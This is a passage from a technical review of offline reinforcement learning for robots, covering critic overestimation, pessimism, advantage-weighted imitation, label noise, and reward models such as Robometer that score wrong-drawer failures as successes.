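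Nair and colleagues gave soft actor-critic, a standard bootstrapping method that samples next actions from its current policy, 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs of the running task. It learned about as well as it did with no recordings. Pretraining the policy by cloning did not help much either, since performance dropped at the start of further training. Nair and colleagues attribute the failure to errors that accumulate when next actions fall outside the data.

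### Repeated improvement on the same data

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard theorem for an exact critic: a policy that picks the best action according to the old policy's true values is at least as good as the old policy, and repeating the procedure leads towards the best policy. But repetition can make things worse when the critic is estimated and the dataset is fixed. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) call this *iterative error exploitation* in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*.

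They suppose that the critic misses its target by an amount ε(s,a) that stays the same in every round, because the data stay the same. The estimate for a policy π is then

Q̂(s,a) = true quality under π + expected discounted sum of ε along π's path.

The critic's errors act as a second reward. Each round shifts the policy towards actions for which the sum of reward and error is high, so the next evaluation includes more of the error.

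Suppose one action has a single-step error of +1 and returns the agent to the same state, while the other actions lead to states without errors. If the policy takes this action with probability p, the critic overestimates its quality by 1/(1 − γp), where γ is the discount factor. The single-step error stays the same, but the overestimate grows as the policy learns to repeat the action. With γ = 0.9, the overestimate is 1.3 at p = 0.25, 5.3 at p = 0.9 and 10 at p = 1.

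Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the effect in a 15-by-15 grid. Every action in the top right corner earns 1 point. Actions along the left and bottom walls earn −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent is given the exact rules of movement, so all its errors come from estimating rewards. The data are 100 runs of 100 steps from a policy that mixes 80 per cent random movement with 20 per cent optimal movement. Each round applies the exponential weighting formula, setting the new policy proportional to π₀ exp(Q̂/T) with T = 0.1.

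If the data contain a wall action only once, its estimated reward has a 31 per cent chance of being positive. With so many noisy squares, a few are likely to seem rewarding, and no new data are collected to correct the estimates. In the run the paper illustrates, the policy was best after one round, and later rounds spread the overestimates across the grid.

When Brandfonbrener and colleagues made a small change, replacing the optimal 20 per cent with movement towards the noisy walls, the result reversed and several rounds did much better than one. The new data included more visits to the walls, which made the reward estimates more accurate. The recorded behaviour also reached the good corner less often, so one round carried less of the corner's value to distant squares.

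They looked for the same effect in simulated running and compared the critic used in training with critics trained from scratch on independent data. The independent critics did not have the training critic's overestimation bias, but their squared errors still grew as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour.

### Which methods are exposed

Because the data contain no record of the ferry, its false value of 90 points can't lead weighted imitation to copy it directly. But weighted imitation is also limited to the actions in the data. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when those actions are all poor, there is nothing better to give more weight to.

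The false value can still affect the scores of recorded actions in two ways. It raises the *target*, and therefore the estimate, for a recorded action that leads to a state where the ferry is available. It also raises the *baseline* in that state, which is an average that includes the ferry's value, and so lowers the advantage of every recorded action there.

A policy trained only on recorded actions can still propose actions that are not in the data. If half of the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy with a single bell-shaped distribution will often steer straight at it. A critic that samples from this policy must then estimate the value of an action that no driver took.

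| Method | Next action in the target | Baseline | Queries unseen actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARWIL, AWR | None | Learned value of the state | No |
| Exponential weights with a critic of π₀ | Recorded | Learned value of the state | No |
| IQL | Upper expectile over recorded actions | The same expectile | No |
| AWAC, CRR | Sampled from the learned policy | Average over the learned policy's actions | Yes, in both places |

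Observed returns avoid all three causes of overestimation, but they bring back luck. (AWR's standard version does bootstrap, but only from the values of recorded states.)

IQL never evaluates an unseen action, but it still generalises between recorded actions. Because states rarely repeat exactly, the network estimates the best available value in one state from actions taken in similar states. If those actions would not work as well in the first state, the estimate is too high.

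The error from taking a maximum also occurs in IQL, in a milder form. In the example with two actions worth 50 points, suppose both actions are recorded equally often. When the estimates are 60 and 40, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 58. Averaged over all four cases, the value is 54, compared with 55 for the maximum. This average falls to 52 at τ = 0.7 and to 50 at τ = 0.5, where the expectile is the ordinary mean. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for locomotion. IQL's separate losses protect it from lucky transitions, but they don't remove this bias because it comes from errors in the estimates.

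### Pessimism and rare good actions

A pessimistic critic subtracts a penalty from its value estimates, and the penalty is large where data are sparse. If the penalty exceeds the estimation error everywhere, the critic doesn't overvalue any action. The Survey's version of the guarantee requires good data only on the states and actions that the best policy would visit.

CQL lowers the value estimates for actions that the policy proposes, relative to those for recorded actions. According to *RankQ* (2026), there is no limit to how far it can push the estimates down, so they can drop a lot during long training. A calibrated variant of CQL keeps them from dropping too far.

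Penalizing uncertainty can make an agent avoid good actions that the data rarely or never contain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two options. The recorded option gives 1 point half the time, and the other never appears in the data. The reward models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen option, so an agent with a large enough penalty always chose the recorded one, even when the other gave more reward. An agent without the penalty tried the unseen option during use and kept choosing it if it was better. If it was worse, the agent lost a little reward by trying it.

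Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give a numerical example meant to show pessimism reversing the ranking of two actions, but the ranking doesn't change. The actions are worth 1 and 2, the critic overestimates them by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. The penalised estimates are therefore 1 and 1.6, and the second penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order. Pessimism does harm when the difference in penalties exceeds the difference in estimated value, which is most likely when the better action is only slightly better or very rare.

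Penalties can also lower the estimated values of actions that the data cover well. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a network can spread a penalty to nearby recorded actions, and that bootstrapping then carries the underestimate back to earlier steps. Their method pulls the learned critic towards a critic of π₀, which can raise or lower its estimates. However, if the new policy is better than π₀, its true values are higher, so the correction pulls the estimates too low.

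CRR normally uses a baseline that subtracts the critic's average estimate over a few sampled actions. That average can be too low by chance, which lets poor records through, so Wang and colleagues also tried a more pessimistic baseline that subtracts the highest of the sampled estimates. Under the positive-advantage rule, this changed most scores on nine simulated tasks only modestly, but it cut the score for a running humanoid from 412 to 226.

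Ni and colleagues control overestimation without a penalty. They use learned models of the environment to predict many steps of reward before adding the critic's estimate to the target. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate's weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps, 53 per cent after 64 and less than 1 per cent after 512. But errors in the models may accumulate instead. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods, and it did best on low-quality data and medium-quality data with moderate coverage.

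### Several critics

A common form of pessimism is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Suppose the critics' errors are independent in the example with two actions worth 50 points. The lower estimate for each action is then 60 a quarter of the time and 40 otherwise. The higher of the two actions' estimates averages 48.75, so the 5-point overestimate from a single critic becomes an underestimate of 1.25 points. For any one action, the lower estimate is 5 points too low on average.

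If both critics make the same errors, the target stays at 55, and their agreement gives no warning.

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics to choose the next action and a third to value it, and caps that value at the average of the first two critics' estimates. The method had the highest mean return in all 12 combinations of algorithm and task tested, but the agents collected new data during training. With fixed recordings, all three critics would learn from data with the same gaps, and the extra networks would still add computation to training.

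### When one round is enough

Engineers can also train a critic of π₀ on recorded next actions and improve the policy only once. The training targets then include no unseen actions, and there are no later rounds of improvement to exploit the critic's errors. The policy can still favour a recorded action that the critic overrates, but the mistake doesn't feed back into the critic.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one round, five rounds and continual alternation between critic and policy, using the same code for each. On recordings of a moderately skilled one-legged hopper, one round scored 83.3, five rounds 53.0 and continual alternation 54.2. On random movements of a two-legged runner, the scores were 6.9, 13.7 and 16.3, in the same order. Further rounds helped there because random data leave more room for improvement and cover more actions, which leaves less critic error for the policy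 to exploit. These policies maximised the critic's estimate while staying close to π₀, instead of using weighted imitation.

The paper also reported that one round often beat the best published iterative methods, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that some of the earlier scores came from an older version of the benchmark. When the versions matched, one round of exponential weighting totalled 684.6 over nine locomotion datasets, close to the 698.5 for CQL and 692.4 for IQL, and it was simpler than either.

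The one-round method did far worse in mazes that require joining parts of different runs. It scored at most 0.3 out of 100 on four medium and large mazes, while IQL scored between 40 and 71. A critic of π₀ estimates how well an action will turn out if the agent then goes back to the recorded behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small maze whose data contain one optimal run and 99 random ones. Random movement rarely reaches the goal, so states far from the goal look almost worthless whatever the agent does next, and noise hides the differences between actions.

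*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) accepts the same limit in a method for industrial control. It notes that an agent can still combine actions from different runs by making the one-round choice separately in each state, and may exceed the best recorded return. The maze results suggest that this works only if the values under π₀ still rank better actions higher.

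In the most direct recent test, *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) split one large policy update into as many as four smaller ones, each anchored to the policy before it. On nine locomotion datasets, one update and four gave similar average scores when the total step was small (66.6 and 69.1). With larger total steps, scores were very low in 53.7 per cent of task and step-size combinations with one update, and in 25.0 per cent with four.

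Part of the gain may come from safer critic targets, not only from smaller updates. Only the first policy in the chain supplies next actions for those targets, and its smaller step keeps those actions closer to the data. Consistent with this, the average score hardly changed when Choi and colleagues anchored the later policies to the first one instead of to their immediate predecessors.

They also started from weighted imitation with an IQL critic. Adding more stages improved the results on one mixed hopper dataset, but on expert data for the hopper and the runner, returns collapsed with the extra stages and stayed high with a single stage of weighted imitation. The later stages followed the critic's estimates for newly sampled actions, so they were no longer protected by copying only recorded ones. Those estimates were probably especially unreliable because expert recordings contain few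 alternative actions.

A simple critic can also work well over many rounds if new data are collected as the policy changes. In *QPILOTS* (2026), a SARSA critic guided a robot policy to 90 per cent success on one simulated task, outperforming critics trained with observed returns, IQL and a fourth method. The robot kept recording new attempts, so the critic could learn from the results of the actions it had led the robot to take.

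## How critic errors change which actions are copied

When a critic overrates a recorded action, weighted imitation copies that action too often, by an amount that depends on the weight function. The same error can multiply an action's weight several hundredfold under one function and have no effect under another.

### From error to weight

Suppose the critic estimates an action's advantage as A + δ, where A is the true advantage and δ is the error. The exponential weight is then

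exp((A + δ)/T) = exp(A/T) × exp(δ/T).

An overestimate of 2 multiplies an action's weight by 7.4 at T = 1 and by about 400 at T = 1/3. Suppose demonstrators take an action in 1 per cent of decisions, and it is no better or worse than the alternatives. With this overestimate, the learned policy takes it 7 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 80 per cent at T = 1/3. An equally large underestimate would do little harm, because it could at most eliminate the original 1 per cent.

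A critic gives the same score to every record of the same action in the same state, so its error does not average out across records as luck does. More records help only if they make the critic more accurate.

The table shows the couriers' average points if a critic overrates the shortcut, whose true quality is 16 points below the motorway's.

| Overestimate of the shortcut | Exponential, T = 20 | Exponential, T = 5 | Positive advantage only |
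|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 59.4 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 30 | 49.3 | 44.9 | 44.0 |

Plain cloning averages 52 points. All three weightings do better than that if the overestimate is below 16 points, and worse if it is above. Lowering the temperature does not change this threshold, but it increases both the gain below it and the loss above it. The effect is most extreme under the positive-advantage rule, where an overestimate of 15 points does the firm no harm but one of 17 leaves only shortcuts in the training data.

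### Errors shared by a whole state

If the critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the ratios between those actions' exponential weights stay the same, just as they do when a baseline is subtracted. The error therefore doesn't change how much the model copies each action, as long as the model can fit every state.

Critic errors can come from the baseline. IQL, for example, learns state values separately from action values. If a state's value is 2 points too low, every action recorded there looks 2 points better than it is, and at temperature T = 1 the training loss weights the state 7.4 times as heavily as it should. A network too small to fit every state well will then fit this one at the expense of others.

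A larger network can raise scores substantially. Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pooled recordings made for different tasks and trained several methods on them. With a larger network, AWAC's total score over four simulated bodies rose from 276 to 356. But a method that does not weight records improved even more, so shared errors were probably not the main problem.

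Under the positive-advantage rule, shared errors do not always cancel. If the baseline is much too low, the rule keeps every record in the state, which is the same as plain cloning. If it is much too high, the rule removes them all, and the policy must extrapolate from other states. CRR's usual baseline avoids both problems because it comes from the same critic as the estimate. A shared error therefore raises both equally.

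### Records with an advantage near zero

A critic error reverses the positive-advantage rule's decision only if it is larger than the action's true advantage and has the opposite sign. Small errors therefore change the decision only for actions that are close to average, and each of these mistakes does little harm. Such mistakes were still common in Grigsby and Qi's tests, where many advantage estimates changed sign at random.

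Part of this randomness came from the baseline, which averaged the critic's estimates for only four sampled actions. Even with a perfect critic, the standard deviation of such an average is half that of the individual actions' qualities. If the errors are Gaussian and a record's true advantage is a quarter of the standard deviation of individual actions' qualities, its estimated advantage has the wrong sign 31 per cent of the time.

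Random errors from sampling actions are fairly harmless, because training revisits each record many times and samples new actions each time. A record that passes on 69 per cent of visits has an average weight of 0.69, so the random errors turn the strict pass-or-fail rule into a smooth weight function. The critic's own errors last longer. Grigsby and Qi found that the distribution of estimated advantages changed little after the first few thousand training steps, so a record that the critic wrongly rejects early on may stay rejected.

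Some designers smooth the critic's scores before filtering. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) record robots doing an easy task, such as pulling a peg out of a hole, and play the recording backwards to demonstrate the harder opposite task. They smooth the critic's scores over time, drop frames that score below a threshold, and set a minimum length for both kept and dropped stretches. Averaging the scores of nine neighbouring frames would reduce independent errors to a third of their size, but would not reduce an error that affects the whole stretch.

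### What clipping hides

Many methods cap the exponential weight, often at 20. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) trains a small agent partly on actions suggested by a large vision-language model and caps each suggestion's weight at 20. With this cap, the weight stops rising when the estimated advantage reaches about 3T. At T = 1/3, an average action that the critic overrates by 2 gets a weight of 20 instead of about 400.

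The cap also removes differences between high-scoring actions. Suppose T = 1 and the critic correctly estimates one action's advantage as 6, but estimates an average action's advantage as 4 when it is really 0. Without a cap, their weights are about 403 and 55, so the better action counts about seven times as much. With the cap, both weights are 20. An engineer monitoring the capped weights could not tell whether an action's estimated advantage was 4 or 40.

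If the temperature is very low, almost every action with a clearly positive advantage estimate gets the maximum weight, and almost every action with a clearly negative one gets a weight near zero. Grigsby and Qi note that clipped exponential weights then begin to behave like the positive-advantage rule.

### What normalising hides

Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on exponential weights as dividing the temperature by ten. A temperature that suits one task may therefore be far too low for another with larger rewards, and a given critic error will affect the weights differently in each. To avoid this, many programs rescale the advantages before computing the weights.

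Tuning was still necessary after rescaling in Grigsby and Qi's 2021 tests. One variant standardised the critic's outputs with a technique called PopArt. Lowering that variant's temperature from 1/3 to 1/10 raised the two-legged walker's return from less than a third of the best published at the time to well above it. But the one-legged hopper, which had matched the best published return at 1/3, failed almost completely at 1/10.

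*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained robot policy by weighted imitation in a way that is less sensitive to critic errors. It rescales the advantages in each training batch so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then weights each record by exp(3 × rescaled advantage). The weights always lie between 1 and about 20, so a batch of 256 records has an effective size of at least 46 whatever the critic's estimates. One setting worked for all the paper's tasks. As Tang and colleagues point out, the critic can still rank actions incorrectly.

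Rescaling advantages can reduce the effect of accurate scores on the weights. Suppose every advantage in a batch lies between 0 and 1, except one that the critic wrongly puts at 10. Rescaling shrinks the others to between 0 and 0.1, so their weights vary only from 1 to 1.35, while the overrated record gets a weight of 20.

Rescaling can also amplify meaningless differences between scores. If all the actions in a batch are equally good and the estimates differ only by tiny errors, rescaling stretches those errors over the full range, and one record gets 20 times the weight of another. Without rescaling, the errors would hardly matter. Bonetta and colleagues describe this safer behaviour in their agent. Before it has had any success, the critic may know very little, and the weighting acts much like plain cloning.

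Large random weights may do little damage, because errors unrelated to the actions cancel on average. Tang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the advantages among the records. Average success on four simulated tasks was 55.3 per cent with shuffled advantages, 55.9 with equal weights and 62.2 with the real advantages. Each figure is based on only 240 test episodes, so even the larger differences could be due to chance. The critic's own errors are more dangerous than shuffled ones, because they can favour the same wrong action every time.

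Another form of normalising divides each weight by the total for its batch. A record's influence then depends on the other records in the batch, and the least bad record in a poor batch can get a large share of the weight. Cetin and colleagues note that this makes the training estimates biased and more variable than drawing records in proportion to their weights. But their version that drew records this way did no better than AWAC, so the bias and extra variance were probably not what limited performance.

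### How far the weights move a policy

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how much advantage weighting changes the actions a policy takes. They trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot that moves a ball, all from the same initial network. One policy used plain cloning. Another added a term that weighted recorded actions by their exponential advantage, capped at 20. They drew a reference region designed to contain 95 per cent of the cloned policy's actions. 6.8 per cent of the cloned policy's actions fell outside it, compared with 31.3 per cent of the weighted policy's. The critic gave higher advantages to the actions outside the region.

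Weighting is meant to change which actions the policy copies to some extent, so the 31.3 per cent is not an error rate. If reweighting alone explains the change, actions outside the region had about six times the average weight of those inside, which is possible with weights capped at 20. The test does not show whether the critic was right to prefer them, because the region covers what the cloned policy usually does, and a rare but excellent recorded action could also lie outside it.

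The evidence comes from one task and a two-dimensional projection of the actions, and Lin and colleagues say it is not a formal test of whether actions lie outside the data. In a separate experiment, they varied the strength of CQL's pessimism on a task with two cubes, and the setting with the fewest actions outside the region did not have the highest success rate.

### Can critics recognise poor demonstrations?

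Tang and colleagues tested whether a critic gives higher advantages to the better actions in a dataset. They used four tasks in which a simulated robot hand operates objects such as a tap or a laptop. Half of each dataset came from expert policies. For the other half, they added random disturbances to the experts' actions until the success rate fell from nearly 100 to below 20 per cent. They trained the critic from task success alone, without labels showing which half each record came from.

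The critic's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 across the four tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen clean action scores higher than a randomly chosen noisy one. A value of 0.5 means the scores distinguish the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a large difference in weight. Clean actions got 2.1 to 2.6 times the weight of noisy ones, so their share of the total weight rose from half to about 69 per cent. If the two groups' scores were Gaussian, keeping only the highest-scoring half of the records would have raised that share to about 79 per cent.

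This was also an easy test. The disturbances made most runs fail, so the success reward was a strong indicator of which records were noisy. The critic also scored the same records it was trained on. Real demonstrators may differ much more subtly, and their runs may all succeed.

In a second test, which came closer to that situation, the team reviewed 70 successful human demonstrations of inserting a tube and marked the steps that contained detours, hesitation or jerky movement. They then counted how many of the marked steps had an advantage in the lower half for their run. Chance alone would put 50 per cent there.

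| Problem | Steps marked | Share in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 484 | 71.3% |
| Detour | 978 | 64.0% |
| Jerky movement | 294 | 50.7% |

The critic tended to give low scores to behaviour that wasted time, but not to jerky movement. The reward was for success, and discounting made earlier success worth more, so jerkiness that caused no delay would not lower the return. Almost three in ten of the hesitant steps still scored in the upper half. The figures are also less certain than the number of steps suggests, because many steps belong to the same pause or detour.

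Such imperfect weights may still be useful. On five tasks with real robots, the weighted method succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts, compared with 45 for the cloned policy it started from.

### Reducing advantages to yes or no

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, turn each estimated advantage into a positive or negative label. Their method, RECAP, trains robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso:

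1. A critic predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds.
2. The program estimates each action's advantage from the rewards that followed and the critic's predictions.
3. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the action gets a positive label.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the program always supplies a positive label.

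The team sets the threshold so that about 30 per cent of demonstrations count as positive during initial training, and usually about 40 per cent of the robots' own attempts do during later training. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to 10 per cent because training on good demonstrations had produced reliable but slow policies.

RECAP conditions the policy on the label instead of weighting the records. But with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, requesting a positive label gives the same policy as copying only the positive records, so labelling errors have the same effect in both methods.

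The labels limit the effect of very large errors. Once an estimate is above the threshold, raising it by another 200 points does not change its label. Because the threshold is a percentile of the task's own estimates, the labels also don't depend on the scale of the rewards or change when an error raises all the estimates equally.

Because labels are only positive or negative, the policy cannot distinguish an action just above the threshold from an outstanding one, and a small critic error near the threshold can reverse a label. Accepting a fixed percentage of attempts also causes mistakes. If 80 per cent of the attempts were good and the threshold accepted 40 per cent, even a perfect critic would label half of the good ones negative. During initial training, the advantage also uses the observed return of the whole run, so luck can affect the label.

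When a person takes control to correct the robot, Amin and colleagues always label the correction positive, whatever the critic's judgment. This prevents the critic from rejecting good corrections, but it also gives a positive label to any bad ones. The team acknowledges that even experts' corrections vary in quality.

RECAP folded more laundry per hour than advantage-weighted regression trained on the same robot data. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of binary labels, because the two methods also started from different pre-trained models and used the data differently.

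*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that uses no estimated advantages. Human operators mark each run as a success or a failure, and the shared policy copies only successful runs. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches the successful runs for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on the closest matches, usually ten. In a phone-packaging task with 96 robots, the success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. The robots kept collecting new data throughout, which probably contributed to the gain.

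With this method, a critic's errors cannot affect the weights, but a clumsy movement in a successful run still counts as a good example. If the movement resembles what happened before a failure, the search can make the policy train on it more often.

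## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Even a critic that estimates returns perfectly will give misleading scores if the rewards it learned from are wrong. Wrong success labels cause the same problem, whether they come from a person or from a program that processes camera images. The harm depends mostly on whether the labeling errors favour particular actions.

### Three kinds of reward error

In *random mislabeling*, mistakes are equally likely whatever the robot did. An operator who presses the wrong button in one run out of ten makes this kind of error.

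In *systematic mislabeling*, the chance of a mistake depends on the robot's behaviour. A success detector might count any open drawer as a success, even if the robot opened the wrong one. Human raters and programs that check language models' answers can also make systematic errors.

A *proxy for a different goal* can be accurate, but it measures something other than what the designers want. Examples include robomimic's operator ratings, which mostly reflected speed on the nut task, and a threshold on the return. More careful labelling does not help, because the labels are already correct.

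One formula covers all three. Suppose the learner copies only the records labelled as successes, and let M(a) be the probability that a record of action a gets that label. The learned policy is then π₀ × M/M̄, where M̄ is the average of M over the recorded actions. For a single decision, the true success rate changes by

Cov(Q, M)/M̄.

Cov is the covariance across the recorded actions. It is positive if better actions tend to get more success labels. With correct labels, M equals Q and the formula gives the variance of quality divided by average quality, as before.

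If each label flips with probability e, then M = e + (1 − 2e)Q, and the covariance of M and Q is (1 − 2e)Var(Q). This is positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so random flips below that rate shrink the gain but don't reverse it. If the labels instead add an error b(a) that depends on the action, the covariance is Var(Q) + Cov(Q, b), which is negative when the errors favour worse actions strongly enough. A proxy's covariance with Q isn't guaranteed to be positive.

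Suppose a robot's recordings contain two grips equally often. The firm grip succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the loose grip 40 per cent, so plain cloning succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The table compares random flips of the success labels with a detector whose only mistake is marking some of the loose grip's failures as successes.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Success with random flips | Success when the detector favours the loose grip |
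|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| 20% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 63.0% | 57.8% |

With 20 per cent of labels wrong, the biased detector cancels the whole benefit of copying successes, and with 30 per cent wrong, the policy is worse than plain cloning. Repeating the procedure with fresh runs would widen the difference. At 30 per cent, random flips would still eventually produce a policy that always uses the firm grip, while the biased detector would produce one that always uses the loose grip.

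Random label flips remove more of the gain when success is rare. In this example, flipping 10 per cent of the labels removes 17 per cent of the gain. If only 5 per cent of runs truly succeeded, the same flip rate would remove 71 per cent, because about two thirds of the runs labelled as successes would be failures.

### Flipping labels at random

*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random label flips on simulated robots. A critic scores stretches of 20 actions from the robots' own attempts. Within each task, the top 30 per cent get a positive label and the rest a negative one. As in RECAP, the policy trains on both kinds with the label as an input, and is then run with the label set to positive. This is supervised imitation, not reinforcement learning, and it doesn't weight the records.

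The team flipped some of the critic's labels but left the human demonstrations labelled positive. The table shows success rates on two benchmarks that vary conditions such as camera position and lighting in familiar tasks.

| Labels on the robots' attempts | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|
| From the critic | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
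| Shuffled within each task | 81.7% | 39.6% |
| No labels | 81.6% | 39.8% |

The flips reduced the labels' benefit, as the theory predicts, and neither level pushed success below that of unlabelled cloning. But flipping the first 10 per cent of labels did surprisingly large damage, removing 60 per cent of their advantage over shuffled labels on LIBERO-Plus and half of it on RoboTwin. If every label was equally likely to flip, about 79 per cent of the stretches marked positive would still have been correctly labelled, which suggests a loss closer to 30 per cent.

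One possible reason is that a few bad actions can make a long task fail. Another is that the 87.0 per cent baseline is unusually high. Almost any change to the standard settings lowered it by a similar amount. Labelling the top 20 per cent as positive gave 84.2 per cent, and labelling the top 40 per cent gave 84.5 per cent. Training five critics instead of two gave 84.7 per cent, although the five critics' value estimates were slightly more accurate. The flips themselves may therefore have caused a drop of less than 3.2 points.

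The labels clearly contained useful information, because success fell to 66.8 per cent when Zhao and colleagues requested negative behaviour from the same trained policy. They warn, however, that randomly flipping labels does not test for systematic errors, such as a critic that consistently gives rare recoveries the wrong score.

### A reward model that confuses two drawers

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a systematic error in Robometer, a published reward model that scores a robot's attempt from eight camera images and the instruction. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but some failed attempts opened the upper drawer instead.

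In this experiment, the robot policy made new attempts in simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusted the policy towards higher rewards. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows how those rates changed with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
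|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 9.2 points more often than policies trained on the true reward (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 13.0 points). The effect carried over to a physical robot, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of 120 trials, compared with 10.0 per cent for policies trained on true completion.

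An engineer who monitored only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from all failures also looked good, at 0.85, but for wrong-drawer failures alone it was only 0.54, little better than chance. Most failed attempts opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer easily separated these from successes. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17 per cent of the failures, so they hardly affected the overall AUROC.

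Robometer recommends a training method that ends an attempt as soon as the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment with the same drawers, 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and 73 per cent of successes passed this test. If the test were used to filter a dataset with equal numbers of both, it would keep more wrong-drawer failures than successes.

### What the drawer result means for weighted imitation

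Luo and colleagues' explanation uses the same formula as AWR, so it applies directly to exponential weights. An outcome becomes more common if its average weight is above the overall average. At high temperatures, this means its average *score* must be above the overall average.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes therefore became more common, and low-scoring failures became less common. Wrong-drawer failures did not have to score higher than successes to increase.

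Luo and colleagues checked the explanation by reweighting 512 attempts from the original policy, with the temperature chosen so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The reweighting predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. In the trained policies, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Since exponentially weighted imitation aims to reproduce the reweighted attempts, it should have much the same problem.

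There is a little direct evidence that it does. After 600 steps of imitation weighted by Robometer's scores, another policy in the study had 7 wrong-drawer failures in 32 attempts, up from 1. The sample is small, and the study had no comparison policy trained on the true reward.

A strict filter that keeps only the highest-scoring attempts could do worse. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores to rank 20,992 attempts, including 6,340 successes and 3,636 wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures made up 156 of the top 256 attempts and 13 of the top 16. Many of these attempts came from policies already trained on Robometer, so an ordinary archive might contain fewer high-scoring mistakes.

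Engineers can use the same reasoning to run a check before training. They label a sample of attempts by hand, then compare the average score of a suspicious kind of failure with the average score of the attempts it could replace. The check was correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. In weighted imitation, engineers know the weight function, so they can compare the average weights directly.

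In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a similar decoy. It chose a cube mainly by position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the correct cube. The relevant scores are therefore those for decoy stacks and correct stacks. In one arrangement, Robometer scored decoy stacks higher than correct ones (0.67 against 0.55), and training raised decoy stacks from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. In the other two arrangements tested, correct stacks scored higher and training eliminated decoy stacks.

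To correct the reward, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position, re-rendered the images and scored the attempt again. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. The correction needs a simulator that can reset the objects, so it can't be applied directly to recordings of a real robot.

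### Progress instead of advantage

Some weighted imitation methods use predicted progress as the score. *χ0* trains a model to predict from two images of a run how much progress the robot made between them, then uses that prediction as the advantage in advantage-weighted cloning.

The method predicts the change in progress between two images directly, partly to reduce noise. If it instead estimated progress at each image and subtracted, independent errors of 5 percentage points in each estimate would produce an error of about 7 in the difference, which can easily hide the small change that occurs in a second or two. The method also divides a task into stages, because similar images can occur at very different points in a long task. Its developers report that the resulting scores were more stable and improved overall performance.

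Even an accurate measure of progress differs from an advantage, because it includes the effect of chance. For example, the robot gets credit when a shirt happens to fall flat.

Measuring progress by elapsed time adds a systematic error. In a run that takes 20 seconds, every second counts as 5 per cent of the task, including seconds spent fumbling. A model trained on many runs may partly correct this, because a dropped shirt looks like an earlier stage of the task. But if most demonstrators drop the shirt at the same point, the model will learn to treat the drop as normal progress.

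Visible progress can also be towards the wrong goal. The training method recommended for Robometer uses the success test and rewards predicted progress, but it too produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than true completion.

### Good results from wrong rewards

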